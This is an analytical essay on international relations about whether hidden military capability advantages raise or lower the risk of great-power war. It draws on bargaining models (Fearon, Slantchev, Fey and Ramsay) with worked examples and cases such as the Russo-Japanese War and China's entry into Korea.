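# Whether secret capability advantages make great-power war more or less likely

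## What a hidden advantage is, and what its effect is measured against

A hidden advantage is a military capability that makes a state stronger than its rival believes it to be. Great powers, the few states strong enough to compete for leadership in world politics, have long sought such advantages in codebreaking, submarine tracking, stealth aircraft and cyber weapons, because a rival cannot prepare for a weapon it does not know about. The political effect is harder to work out. Governments decide whether to threaten, concede or fight based on how strong they think the other side is, and a well-kept secret makes that estimate too low. Secrecy may therefore help cause a war, but it may also prevent an attack that a frightened rival would have launched had it known about the advantage.

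The problem is sharpest for what Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call clandestine capabilities, which lose much or all of their military value once the rival learns of them. Most weapons, such as tanks, remain useful after the enemy learns about them. But in the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and its leaders kept this quiet because they feared countermeasures, the changes a rival makes to reduce the value of a capability it has learned about (in this case, quieter submarines). A spy ring then gave the secret away, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to regain part of the advantage it had lost. Secrecy also has a drawback, because adversaries who never learn of such capabilities remain, as the article *Conceal or Reveal?* puts it, "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power".

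A state can have a hidden advantage without being the stronger side. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) recounts that on the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan's hidden advantage was the gap between those even odds and the much lower odds the Russians gave it.

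### What a state can hide

A state can hide that a capability exists, how strong it is, how it works, or whether it would use it. According to East German intelligence sources that Green and Long cite, the United States developed an electronic-warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command of nuclear and other forces, and gave Moscow no sign that it existed. With the submarines, the secret was presumably the capability's strength. Soviet admirals could assume that the US Navy was hunting their submarines, but they did not know how often it found them.

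In the later 1980s, Washington let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real and growing in number and capability while, by Green and Long's account, feeding them false information about how stealth worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. The mechanism stayed secret, but Moscow had a roughly correct idea of the capability it faced, so the hidden advantage was rather small despite the heavy secrecy. In July 1914, the doubt that mattered most to Berlin was whether Britain would use its forces at all, and German leaders discounted the warnings that reached them as possible bluff.

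It also matters whether the rival suspects anything. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a law-review article about what governments keep from their own citizens, uses the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets. The target of a shallow secret knows or suspects that someone is withholding something, while the target of a deep secret has no idea that there is anything to find out. The difference is large when the target is a rival state. A government that suspects a secret weapon can spy, hedge, or spend money on countermeasures, and may overestimate the weapon, whereas a government with no suspicion does none of this.

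Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree, and two of his complications apply to states at war or near it. First, depth depends on how broadly one describes the secret. Every great power knows that its rivals run secret weapons programmes, so at that level hardly any military secret is deep, though a particular programme may be. Second, people within a government know different things, so an intelligence analyst may suspect a secret that the ministers deciding on war have never heard of.

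Formal models of war mostly cover shallow secrets, where the uninformed state has a list of the kinds of opponent it may be facing and a probability for each. That state makes some allowance for the secret even when it guesses badly. Fearon argues that rational leaders should distrust their own estimate of the odds because they know the other side has information they lack. A rival that has never thought of a particular capability cannot allow for it, so one should be careful about applying the models to that case.

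### The basic bargaining model

Explanations of war now usually start from a simple bargaining theory, which treats war as a failure to strike a bargain. The older view was that states fought because victory was worth more than the war would cost. An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) compares this change to the Copernican Revolution in form, though not in importance.

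Two states, A and B, are in dispute over something they could divide, with a total value of 100. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, A loses *c*A by fighting and B loses *c*B. War is then worth 100*p* − *c*A to A on average, and 100(1 − *p*) − *c*B to B. Each state will accept any settlement that gives it more than war would. For A, that means any settlement that gives it more than 100*p* − *c*A, and for B, any that gives A less than 100*p* + *c*B. The settlements between those two limits, which both sides prefer to war, are called the bargaining range.

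If A has a 70% chance of winning and war costs each side 10, war is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to A and 30 − 10 = 20 to B. A prefers any share above 60 to war, and B prefers any share above 20, so both prefer a split that gives A between 60 and 80. A 70–30 split leaves each side 10 better off than war, because neither bears the cost of fighting.

The width of this range is the two costs added together, 20 in the example, whatever the odds. If A's chance rises to 90%, the range runs from 80 to 100, which is just as wide. In this simple setting, a shift in strength that both sides can see changes who gets what but gives neither side a reason to fight.

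That is why war between informed states is a puzzle. When the fighting stops, the two sides will have some division of the prize and both will be poorer, but they could have agreed on the same division at the start. Even if A expects to profit from war because 60 is far more than it holds today, both sides would still prefer a settlement at 65 to war. Fearon argues that the absence of a world government does not resolve the puzzle, since it explains why nobody stops states from fighting but not why they would choose something so wasteful.

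The result rests on three assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not be risk-seeking, meaning that they like a sure half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. And the prize must be divisible, or the two sides must be able to make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. This third assumption looks the weakest. Fearon defends it by noting that states have bought and sold territory, and that President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it, though the war still happened. Fearon concedes that nationalism has made such trades harder, but he attributes the difficulty more to domestic politics than to the land being indivisible.

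The model also treats each state as a single rational actor that bears the losses from its own wars. It leaves out leaders who let their soldiers bear those losses, or who deceive themselves about the odds. Fearon thinks the first case is very important in practice and excludes it only to see which explanations remain. He finds two of them convincing. One is that a side has private information about its own strength or willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

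The model also helps to distinguish hidden strength from hidden resolve and hidden weakness. Strength enters through *p*. Resolve, which is how much cost a state will bear for what is in dispute, enters through the cost terms. Fearon measures these relative to the value of the stakes, so a state that cares intensely about the stakes has a low *c*. A state with hidden resolve is therefore more willing to fight than its rival thinks, but no more likely to win. With hidden weakness, the rival overestimates the state's *p* and tends to concede too much, whereas hidden strength leads it to concede too little. States have motives for both kinds of pretence, since looking strong wins concessions and looking weak can protect a plan of attack, but evidence about bluffing strength is poor evidence about concealing it.

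### Hidden, compared with what?

Whether a hidden advantage makes war more likely may depend on whether it is compared with the same advantage disclosed or with no advantage at all.

Suppose A has a 50% chance of winning without some new capability and a 70% chance with it. Costs stay at 10 each. If A lacks the capability, the bargaining range runs from 40 to 60. If A has it and B knows, the range runs from 60 to 80. If A has it and B doesn't know, the range is still 60 to 80, but B believes it is 40 to 60. In the private-information argument, this gap causes bargaining to fail.

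The bare one-shot model predicts peace in both open situations, so in that model secrecy can only add to the risk of war, whichever situation it is compared with. Anyone who argues that a hidden advantage can prevent a war has to add something the model leaves out, for instance that B would have attacked before the gap grew wider if it had discovered how fast A was gaining. The claim may still be right, but its defenders have to show that the added factor is real.

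The two comparisons give the most clearly different results when the secret is deep. B is then neither more deterred nor more alarmed than it would be if A had nothing. Only A's conduct differs, because A knows what it has and may turn down terms it would otherwise have accepted. Suppose B launches an attack that it would not have launched had it known of A's secret weapon. Disclosing the weapon would have prevented the war, but never building it would not have, because B would have attacked then as well. Two historians could therefore agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether the secret weapon was to blame, because they used different comparisons.

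The right comparison depends on the decision. A government that already has the capability is choosing whether to hide or reveal it, so it should compare the hidden capability with the same capability disclosed. A government deciding whether to start a secret programme should instead compare against a world without one, as should rivals negotiating a ban.

An advantage that depends on a clandestine capability may not survive disclosure. If A reveals the capability behind its 70% chance of winning, B may find a countermeasure that brings A's chance back to somewhere near 50%. Something like this happened to American submarine tracking, though in that case spies disclosed the capability. The practical alternative to hiding such an advantage is therefore often losing it, unless the holder can reveal what the capability does without revealing how it works, as the United States apparently did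 with stealth.

### Where secrecy can act

Secrecy can affect war at four points, and the same secret need not push in the same direction at each.

Before any challenge, B is deciding whether to test A, and only the strength that B can see will deter it. Once a crisis begins, the two sides bargain under threat of force, and a hidden advantage changes what A will accept but not what B thinks it must offer. While power is shifting from one side to the other, the danger is preventive attack, in which a state attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. A decline that B cannot see gives it no such fear, though one it suspects may. During the war, secrecy affects how the fighting goes and how soon the two sides agree on who is winning. Ultra, the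 intelligence that the Allies obtained from German ciphers in the Second World War, had its effect at this stage.

### Few wars, and very costly ones

The historical record contains few great-power wars, especially recent ones. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, counts about one per decade over the past five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945. Levy's earlier list, reprinted in Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3*, has 119 wars between 1495 and 1975 in which at least one great power fought, including 64 with great powers on both sides. Only nine of those 64 began after 1815, the last being the Korean War.

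These numbers depend on who counts as a great power and what counts as one war. The list counts the Thirty Years' War as four wars. It includes the Korean War because it treats China as a great power from 1949. It treats Japan as one only from 1905, so its 64 wars exclude the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Fearon's main example of a disagreement about relative strength. Counting can't isolate the effect of secrecy when there are only nine wars over a century and a half in which weapons, alliances and regimes all changed. The evidence is also biased, because wars tend to expose hidden capabilities, while secrets that never led to fighting may still be undiscovered in archives.

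Nuclear weapons are one possible reason for the long gap since 1945, though it is disputed whether the gap needs a special reason or could be luck. In the model, they raise the costs of war. If A's chance of winning stays at 70% but war costs each side 60, war is worth 10 to A and −30 to B, and both sides prefer any split that gives A more than 10 to war. A 20-point mistake about the odds was as large as the whole bargaining range when war cost each side 10, but it is less than a quarter of the range at the higher cost, so a secret of a given size is much less likely to prevent a bargain.

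That is too reassuring, because nuclear-armed states can also fight limited wars and use the risk of escalation as a threat. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, models a trade-off that leaders seem to have faced in some crises, between how much military power to use and how much risk to run. In his model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. Military strength therefore still matters between nuclear-armed states, and mistakes about it presumably do too. Another formal study, *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, finds that the nuclear era should be more peaceful, but that the conflicts that do occur may be more aggressive and decisive.

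A hidden advantage can also directly change the cost terms. The cost of nuclear war is so high for an attacker because of the victim's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Missile submarines exist largely to guarantee that capability. Suppose A had a secret ability to find and sink enough of B's submarines to lower its own cost of war from 60 to 10. A would then accept nothing below 60, while B, still counting on its submarines, would think A could be satisfied with anything above 10.

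## How an unseen advantage can make a peaceful bargain fail

A mistake about the bargaining range does not explain a war by itself. Suppose B thinks A would settle for 10, but A would fight rather than take less than 60. The obvious remedy is for A to tell B this. Fearon's private-information argument mainly explains why that remedy often fails.

### Why a wrong guess is not enough

The argument starts from private information. Governments know more than their rivals do about the quality of their forces, their war plans, how long their people would tolerate a war, and what their allies would do. Governments might also disagree about the odds of winning because nationalism clouds one side's judgement or because their analysts read the same complicated evidence differently, but Fearon's model leaves these cases out. Two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same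 estimate, so any disagreement must come from something only one of them knows.

Many explanations of particular wars stop at misjudgment. In the Korean War, for example, North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend South Korea, and the United States then misjudged whether China would defend North Korea. Fearon thinks such explanations are incomplete because a mistaken war hurts both sides, which gives both a reason to correct the mistake beforehand. If they shared their information, they would agree on the odds and could settle somewhere in the bargaining range. An explanation therefore has to identify, in his words, "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure".

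He answers that governments want good terms as well as peace, which gives them motives to exaggerate or hide their strength. Each side knows the other has these motives, so neither trusts the other's claims about its strength.

Fearon proves a version of this formally. One state is about to choose how much to demand, and the other may first announce anything it likes about what it would fight for. If making the announcement does the second state no harm, the first state makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is unchanged. This is because a state with no intention of fighting would make any announcement that led its rival to demand less, so the rival could learn nothing from it. The proof leaves aside cases in which the first state picks its demand at random.

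The crisis of July 1914 is good evidence that honest warnings can fail to convince, but weaker evidence about hidden strength, because what the governments misjudged was resolve. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect in Berlin. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, meanwhile, concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Germany and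 Austria to back down.

States can show strength or resolve more convincingly through costly signals than through words. These are acts, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance, that a weak or unwilling state would not find worthwhile. Fearon doubts that they remove the danger, because some of the most convincing signals work by creating a real risk of war that a weak state would not dare to run. In the extreme case, war is the only proof left, and he thinks a rising state may seek a fight to show that it is stronger than others realise.

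### One offer to a rival that may be stronger than it looks

The earlier example, in which the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting, also shows how an offer can fail. This time B is the state that may have a secret capability. B would win a war 30% of the time without the capability and 70% of the time with it, so war is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to a weak B and 70 − 10 = 60 to a strong B. A does not know which type it faces. It makes one offer, and B either accepts or fights.

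Only two offers make sense. A can leave B 60, which B will accept whether it is weak or strong, or it can leave B 20, which only a weak B will accept. Any offer in between is worse for A than offering 20, because a strong B would still refuse it and a weak B would have accepted 20.

| A's offer | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave B 60 | Peace, A gets 40 | Peace, A gets 40 |
| Leave B 20 | Peace, A gets 80 | War, worth 20 to A |

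A faces what is called the risk-return trade-off, a choice between a generous offer that every opponent accepts and a harsher one that a strong opponent rejects by fighting. The generous offer gives A 40, while the harsh one gives it 80 if B is weak and 20 if B is strong. If *q* is the chance that B has the capability, the harsh offer is worth 80(1 − *q*) + 20*q* to A on average, or 80 − 60*q*. That is more than 40 whenever *q* is below two thirds, so A makes the harsh offer even when it thinks B is somewhat more likely than not to have the capability.

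If A gambles on the harsh offer, war comes exactly when B's secret advantage is real. Openness would have prevented that war, because A would have left B 60 if it had known the truth. The gamble is still reasonable if A puts the chance of a secret advantage at 25%, since the harsh offer is then worth 65 on average and the generous one 40. A would be right to make the same choice in the next crisis.

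A strong B gets 60 from the war, the same as it would have got from the open bargain. The 20 that the war destroys comes entirely out of A's share, so B has nothing to gain by correcting A's mistake. This result depends on A making the only offer, which lets A take the whole gain from peace. If B had some bargaining power, it would lose something from war too. Still, the state with the secret may have much less reason to correct the mistake than the resulting damage would suggest.

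The two-thirds threshold depends on the size of the secret advantage and the cost of war. If the capability adds *g* points to B's chance of winning and the two sides' costs add up to *C*, A gambles whenever *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *C*), which here is 40/60. A capability worth only 10 points would lower the threshold to one third. A larger possible advantage makes A more willing to gamble because A would have to concede more to make an offer that B would accept even with the capability.

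Higher war costs make A more cautious. If war costs each side 60, as in the earlier nuclear example, a weak B would accept nothing rather than fight, while a strong B would settle for 10. By offering nothing instead of 10, A gains 10 if B is weak but gets a war worth −30 to it if B is strong. Offering nothing is therefore better for A only if the chance that B is secretly strong is below 1 in 13.

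A is cautious in this way only if it suspects that the capability might exist. If A has never thought of the capability, it acts as if *q* were zero. It makes the harsh offer without knowing that the offer risks war, and raising the cost of war does not make it more careful, because it expects the offer to be accepted. For this reason, deep secrets seem more dangerous than shallow ones, at least when the uninformed state makes the offer.

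### When the state with the secret makes the demand

Now suppose B makes the demand, and A either accepts it or fights. War is worth 60 to A against a weak B and 20 against a strong B. If A knew B's strength, it would accept demands of up to 40 from a weak B and up to 80 from a strong B, and there would be no war.

A does not know whether B is strong or weak. If A accepted every demand for 80, a weak B would demand 80 too, so A has to refuse often enough that a weak B does no better by bluffing than by asking for 40, which A would accept. A weak B that demands 80 gets 80 if A accepts and a war worth 20 to it if A refuses, so A has to refuse at least two-thirds of the time. A strong B that demands 80 is refused just as often, and each refusal leads to war.

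Asking for less does not solve the problem, because a weak B can copy a modest demand too. Even if B asks for only 60, the least a strong B would accept, A has to refuse at least half the time to discourage bluffing. The exception is when A already thinks B is more likely than not to have the capability, because A would then rather give 60 to any B than fight. If A thinks the capability is less likely than not, it may treat a strong B as a bluffer even when B asks for no more than its strength justifies.

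The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 fits this version fairly well. Japan made a series of proposals over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, and by Fearon's account the Tsar and his advisers conceded little because they did not believe Japan would dare to attack. They were not eager for a war, which they saw as a diversion to the wrong theatre. Japan's hidden advantage came mainly from its clear intelligence on Russian forces in Northeast Asia and its leaders' knowledge of what a decade of reform and training had done for an army that few outsiders had seen fight. Among the European powers, only Britain, Japan's ally, had a comparable idea of the army's quality.

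Fearon argues that Japan could not use this knowledge at the bargaining table. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and Japan might have lost its means of winning if it had explained its plan. He says nearly all historians think the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had. But the Japanese chief of staff's estimate of even odds assumed an immediate attack, so part of the hidden advantage was surprise. Japan would have lost that part by disclosing it, so an informed Russia would have faced a somewhat weaker Japan.

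### Other ways of bargaining

In real crises, governments make counter-offers, stall and bring in mediators, and small changes to a model's bargaining rules can change its predictions. In one model by the political scientists Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar, for example, letting a state go to war immediately after making its own proposal allows peaceful outcomes that the usual timing rules out.

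Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, therefore look for conclusions that hold under any negotiating procedure. They rely on a theorem called the revelation principle, which applies to any negotiation in which each side does the best it can given what the other is doing. Under this theorem, even a complicated negotiation can be replaced with a simpler arrangement in which each state reports its strength to a referee, the referee announces the outcome that the original negotiation would have produced, and neither state gains by lying. If no such arrangement can guarantee peace, then no negotiation can. They also require that either state can always refuse a settlement and fight.

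Jeffrey Banks had already used this approach in 1990 for crises in which only one side has a secret. He found that the state with the secret is at least as likely to end up at war when it is stronger as when it is weaker. Suppose a weak state finds it worth risking war to get better terms. A strong state could do the same and get the same terms, and it would have less to fear from war, so it will run at least as great a risk.

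Fey and Ramsay study cases where both sides have secrets. If the secrets concern the costs of war, Banks's result still holds, and more resolved types fight at least as often as less resolved ones. If they concern strength, only part of the result holds. Any types that never fight are the weakest, and any that always fight are the strongest, but among the types in between, the chance of war need not rise steadily with strength.

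They also show that a hidden advantage, such as a secret weapon, can improve a state's prospects in a crisis only if the crisis carries some risk of war. A bargaining procedure that never led to war would have to give strong and weak states the same terms on average, because otherwise whichever got worse terms would imitate the other.

When only the costs of war are secret, an arbitrator can guarantee peace by proposing to divide the prize according to the odds of victory. Both sides know those odds, and each will prefer the division to war whatever its own costs. When strength is secret, the two sides no longer have agreed odds to use. In the example, a settlement certain to keep the peace would have to give B 60 whether or not it had the capability, leaving A 40. But war is worth 60 − 40*q* to A on average, which is more than 40 whenever *q*, the chance that B has the capability, is below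 one half. No mediator, hotline or sequence of offers can then rule out war.

If the chance that B has the secret advantage is between one half and two thirds, peace can depend on who makes the offer. A would accept a mediator's proposal to leave B 60, because it prefers 40 to fighting, but if A made the offer itself, it would offer B less and risk war. A third state could also secure peace with a subsidy. If the chance is 25%, A needs 50 and B needs 60, so adding 10 to the prize would be enough. Fey and Ramsay note that when the costs of war are small, the subsidy needed can approach the value of the whole prize.

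Leventoğlu and Tarar find peaceful outcomes in a model where states are uncertain about costs, so their result offers only limited reassurance about hidden strength. When a state's strength is hidden, its rival suspects little, and the costs of war are low, better diplomacy may lower the risk of war but cannot remove it. All of this assumes that one state can start a war alone, an assumption that matters in the separate dispute over mutual optimism.

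### Options short of war

So far we have assumed that a crisis ends in either a settlement or a war. In *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, Kenkel and Schram (2023) add "hassling", which is costly coercion short of war, such as sanctions, cyberattacks and limited air strikes. A hidden capability may make a state better at both war and hassling. If it helps more with hassling than with war, states with more hidden strength can be less likely to go to war, the reverse of the usual pattern.

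They illustrate this with a challenger that has harmed a defender. With their payoffs multiplied by 100 to match the scale used above, the defender gets 0 if it accepts the harm. A weak defender gets 5 from hassling and 10 from war, so it goes to war. A strong defender gets 20 from war, more than a weak one does, but it chooses hassling because that gives it 30. If hassling were impossible, both would fight.

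One historical example is Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian nuclear reactor. Israeli leaders thought a nuclear-armed Syria would threaten Israel's existence, and Israel had a covert electronic-warfare capability that could temporarily disable Syrian air defences. The capability would presumably have been valuable in a full-scale war, and under standard models it would make such a war more likely. Israel used it to bomb the reactor and did not start a wider war.

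This is an illustration rather than a test, because nobody knows whether Israel would have gone to war without the capability. It also involves one state bombing another, so even where the exception holds, the alternative to war may be a smaller use of force. In the numerical example, the defender moves last, so the challenger cannot retaliate. Between great powers, the main worry about a limited strike would be retaliation and escalation.

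The exception also covers only some capabilities. Kenkel and Schram show that if hidden strength helps in war more than in hassling, or makes hassling harder, stronger types again fight at least as often as weaker ones. They treat whether the exception applies as an empirical question for each capability. A secret stock of ways into an enemy's computer networks could support either an invasion or a single act of sabotage. A secret ability to find and sink missile submarines seems to have few uses short of war, so the usual result probably applies to it.

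### Why nobody can tell which crisis will end in war

In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) accepts Fearon's private-information argument and concludes that if governments fight because they do not know enough about each other, they cannot know in advance which of their crises will end in war. If a visible sign separated the dangerous crises from the harmless ones, governments would see it and adjust their offers until it no longer predicted anything. Gartzke compares them to an archer who corrects for every steady influence on the arrow, so the remaining misses come from things specific to each shot.

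Researchers can still identify pairs of states that will not fight because they lack the means or have nothing to fight about. Among states that might fight, Gartzke thinks the outcome belongs in the error term, the part of the variation that a statistical model's variables don't explain. In the worked example, if A correctly puts the chance of the secret at 25%, one in four otherwise identical crises will end in war. B will know beforehand which one, but A and outside analysts will not.

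Gartzke also claims that states in such crises should fight about half the time, and that any other rate would show that they held mistaken beliefs. His own example does not support this. Two evenly matched states are dividing 100, and war would lose A 20 and B an unknown amount between zero and some maximum. He argues that A should make the demand that an average opponent would just accept. If the maximum is 50 and every loss up to it is equally likely, A would demand 75 and half of all opponents would fight. But A does better by demanding 65. Only 30% of opponents then fight, and A's average payoff rises from 52.5 to 54.5. The rate of war depends on what A could gain and lose by demanding more, so states can fight in only 30% of crises without holding mistaken beliefs.

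His main point still holds after this correction. Hidden advantages could make war considerably more common without anyone being able to say which crisis would turn violent. A single war in which a secret advantage proved real, such as the war of 1904, is weak evidence that secrecy causes wars, because states presumably also had hidden strengths in crises that ended peacefully. Gartzke concludes that researchers need large samples that include peaceful crises. He accepts that a scholar who knew what the participants were hiding might have predicted the outcome, but warns against inferring a state's hidden resolve from the fact that it fought. The same caution applies to hidden strength, so a historian who blames a war on a secret advantage needs evidence of that advantage from before the fighting began.

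## Why the stronger side may keep silent

Fearon's argument relies on strong states being unable to prove their strength without risking war, but sometimes they can. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a small Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The garrison's commander, John Wilder, had just beaten off a weaker attack and suspected a bluff, so he asked to see the army. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) gives other examples, including Bismarck, who got his way in difficult negotiations in 1887 by showing the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria.

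If proving its strength can be this easy, it seems strange that a strong state would ever fight because its rival had underestimated it, since it could correct the mistake and get better terms. A government that stays silent in this position presumably expects disclosure to harm it, most obviously because the rival will act on what it learns.

### What countermeasures do to the bargain

In the earlier example, B holds the secret capability and war costs each side 10. Fighting with the secret intact is worth 60 to B. If A could not counter the capability after learning of it, B would lose nothing by revealing it, because any settlement would give B at least 60. But if A could find a countermeasure that cut B's chance of winning from 70% to 50%, war would be worth 40 to each side. B could then expect between 40 and 60 from a settlement, so even the best settlement would be worth no more to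 B than fighting with its secret intact.

Disclosure can lead to peace only if the value B loses to countermeasures (*L*) is no greater than the two sides' combined costs of war (*C*). After disclosure, war is worth 60 − *L* to B, and A will concede at most *C* more than that. If the total is below 60, B does better to keep its secret and fight. In the example *L* and *C* are both 20, so B can get at most 60, the same as from fighting without disclosure. This condition comes from simple arithmetic on the example, not from the published models.

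This assumes that B gets the whole gain from avoiding war. If the two sides split the gain evenly, B gets only 50 after disclosure, and the largest loss it can tolerate falls from 20 to 10. But countermeasures may also be expensive, which would raise that limit. If B gets the whole gain and A would have to spend 10 on countermeasures only if war came, A would concede up to 70, and B could tolerate a loss of 30.

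The condition is much easier to meet when war is very costly. If war costs each side 60, the combined costs are 120, and no fall in B's chance of winning can be worth that much. Fear of countermeasures should therefore give nuclear-armed states less reason to risk war with each other. This argument is weaker when the secret itself lowers its holder's costs of war, as an ability to track submarines might.

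When countermeasures are possible, disclosing the capability shifts power toward A, so a problem of private information becomes a commitment problem. If A could credibly promise not to use what it learned, B could reveal the capability and settle for between 60 and 80. But A cannot easily make such a promise, because it will still have the knowledge after the deal is signed. Lindsey notes that an opponent might give in for a while, build up its forces and then demand new terms.

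It also matters how quickly A can counter B's advantage. If A needs ten years to develop a countermeasure, B may enjoy good terms for most of that time, but the advantage may be gone within days if A only has to move its troops to the right place. Plans of attack therefore look like the hardest secrets to bargain with, and secrets about an army's general quality look easier.

Even a capability that would still work against countermeasures may be worth more as a surprise. In 1945 American officials considered demonstrating the atomic bomb to Japan instead of using it without warning. According to Lindsey, they decided against it partly because Japan might have moved prisoners of war near likely targets or concentrated its fighters on intercepting the bombers.

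Countermeasures also change what a state can achieve with words. Fearon's proof that an announcement leaves the rival's demand unchanged applies only when the announcement does not harm the speaker. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models crises in which a threatened state can back down or stand firm, but can also respond in other ways, such as building arms, realigning its alliances or striking first. He finds that ordinary diplomatic statements can then change what a rival believes. Because a threat may provoke such harmful reactions, a state that is bluffing has some reason to keep quiet, but so does a state that intends to carry out its threat.

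### Feigning weakness

Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) models this second temptation. Only B knows whether it is strong or weak. B makes one demand, which A can accept or refuse. If A refuses, there is war, and A decides whether to mobilise extra forces first. Because A makes that decision after hearing the demand, a large demand also serves as a warning that B may be strong. A strong B therefore wants A to believe it is strong while they are bargaining but weak if they fight.

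Slantchev assumes that mobilising is worth its price only against a strong opponent. The following chances of victory for B satisfy that assumption if mobilising costs A 10:

| | A fights with what it has | A mobilises first |
|---|---|---|
| B is strong | 70% | 50% |
| B is weak | 30% | 26% |

Suppose A thinks that B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and fighting again reduces each side's payoff by 10. Slantchev's formulas then give what he calls a feint equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A weak B always demands 55. A strong B demands 70 in 40% of crises and pretends to be weak by demanding 55 in the other 60%. A always accepts 55. It refuses 70 half the time, and then mobilises and fights.

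A strong B averages 55 either way, since demanding 70 gives it an even chance of getting 70 or fighting a war worth 40. A weak B doesn't copy the high demand because it would do badly in a war against a mobilised A.

In this example, every feint ends in a settlement, though a worse one for B than its strength would justify. War comes only when a strong B reveals its strength and A refuses its demand, which happens in one crisis in ten. So the model does not imply that feigned weakness always makes war more likely. Slantchev argues that where both patterns are possible, a strong state that always reveals its strength has to run a higher risk of war for the same high demand than one that sometimes feigns weakness.

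The feint is more dangerous when a strong B would rather fight even a mobilised A than have its modest demand accepted. B would then make that demand only if there were some chance that A would refuse and fight unprepared. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into war. Low costs of war make such luring more likely.

Slantchev finds that states feign weakness less often when surprise is more valuable. If being caught unprepared would be a disaster, A mobilises on a slighter suspicion, so a strong B has to demand even less to avoid alarming it. Feints are more common when mobilising is expensive for A and when A is less suspicious. In the example, a strong B feigns 60% of the time if A thinks there is a 50% chance that its opponent is strong, but only 20% of the time if A puts the chance at 75%.

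In a second version of the model, a strong side, B, and its rival, A, both choose how hard to fight. As A becomes more convinced of B's strength, it fights harder, which lowers B's expected gain from war. The two sides' estimates of their chances of winning can add up to more than one (mutual optimism), and B may have encouraged this on purpose. B then has trouble learning from A's behaviour. If A takes large risks because B has misled it into feeling strong, B will not treat those risks as evidence that A is strong, even when it is.

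Slantchev suggests that the same reasoning may explain why states form secret defensive alliances. A secret ally cannot deter an attacker, but an open alliance might lead the attacker to arm or find allies of its own. He also suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage in crises, because open debate makes it harder for their leaders to hide their willingness to fight. He derives both suggestions from the model and does not test them.

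Lindsey points out that a strong B would have no reason to feign weakness if it could prove its strength without expense or risk of war. In the example, B could show its proof and demand 70, and A would accept rather than fight, because mobilising and fighting would give A no more than the 30 it would keep. Slantchev's model therefore explains silence when convincing the rival means risking war, but it cannot explain why a state would refuse to give its rival something like Wilder's tour.

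### Korea in 1950 and Japan in 1904

Slantchev's main example is China's entry into the Korean War. In late September 1950, UN forces under American command had broken the North Korean army, and Washington had to decide whether to continue north of the 38th parallel and unify Korea. China gave only weak warnings. It issued statements through government-controlled media and sent somewhat contradictory messages through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. It once said that South Korean troops could cross the parallel if American troops did not. China made no obvious preparations for a major war, and Washington concluded that the risk of Chinese intervention was negligible.

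In late November the American command in the Far East still thought that over 440,000 UN troops in Korea faced at most about 70,000 Chinese troops. China had actually moved in more than 300,000. They hid during the day, and any unit that had to march in daylight was under orders to freeze if an aircraft appeared. On 24 November General MacArthur began an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, and a huge Chinese counterattack shattered it.

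The strategist Thomas Schelling found China's secrecy before it entered the Korean War hard to explain. An early and conspicuous entry might have stopped the Americans short of China's border, but China chose a surprise attack "with stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence". Slantchev argues that secrecy made deterrence less likely to work but protected China's chance of winning if deterrence failed. Had China revealed its army, the UN forces, which controlled the air, might have destroyed the troops before they could fight, or the United States might have committed more forces.

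This explanation only works if China wanted to prevent the American advance more than it wanted to fight, and scholars disagree about that. Chen Jian argues that China's leaders were eager for a fight, in which case secrecy sacrificed little deterrence. Others, including Richard Ned Lebow, argue that China's threat was credible and that Washington wrongly dismissed it. On that view, deterrence failed more because of how the Americans read the warnings than because of how China gave them. Slantchev rejects both accounts, but he accepts that by the time Mao made up his mind, China may have been unable to deter the United States without open Soviet support. If so, secrecy made the Chinese attack more effective but did not cause the war with China.

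There is less reason to suspect that Japan preferred war in 1904, since Fearon describes it as ready to compromise. Its hidden advantage included both the quality of its army and a plan for a surprise attack. Japan could perhaps have shown how good its army was without weakening it, for instance by letting Russian officers watch it train, though Russia could still have responded by sending more troops east. But the plan for a surprise attack would have lost most of its value if Japan had revealed it.

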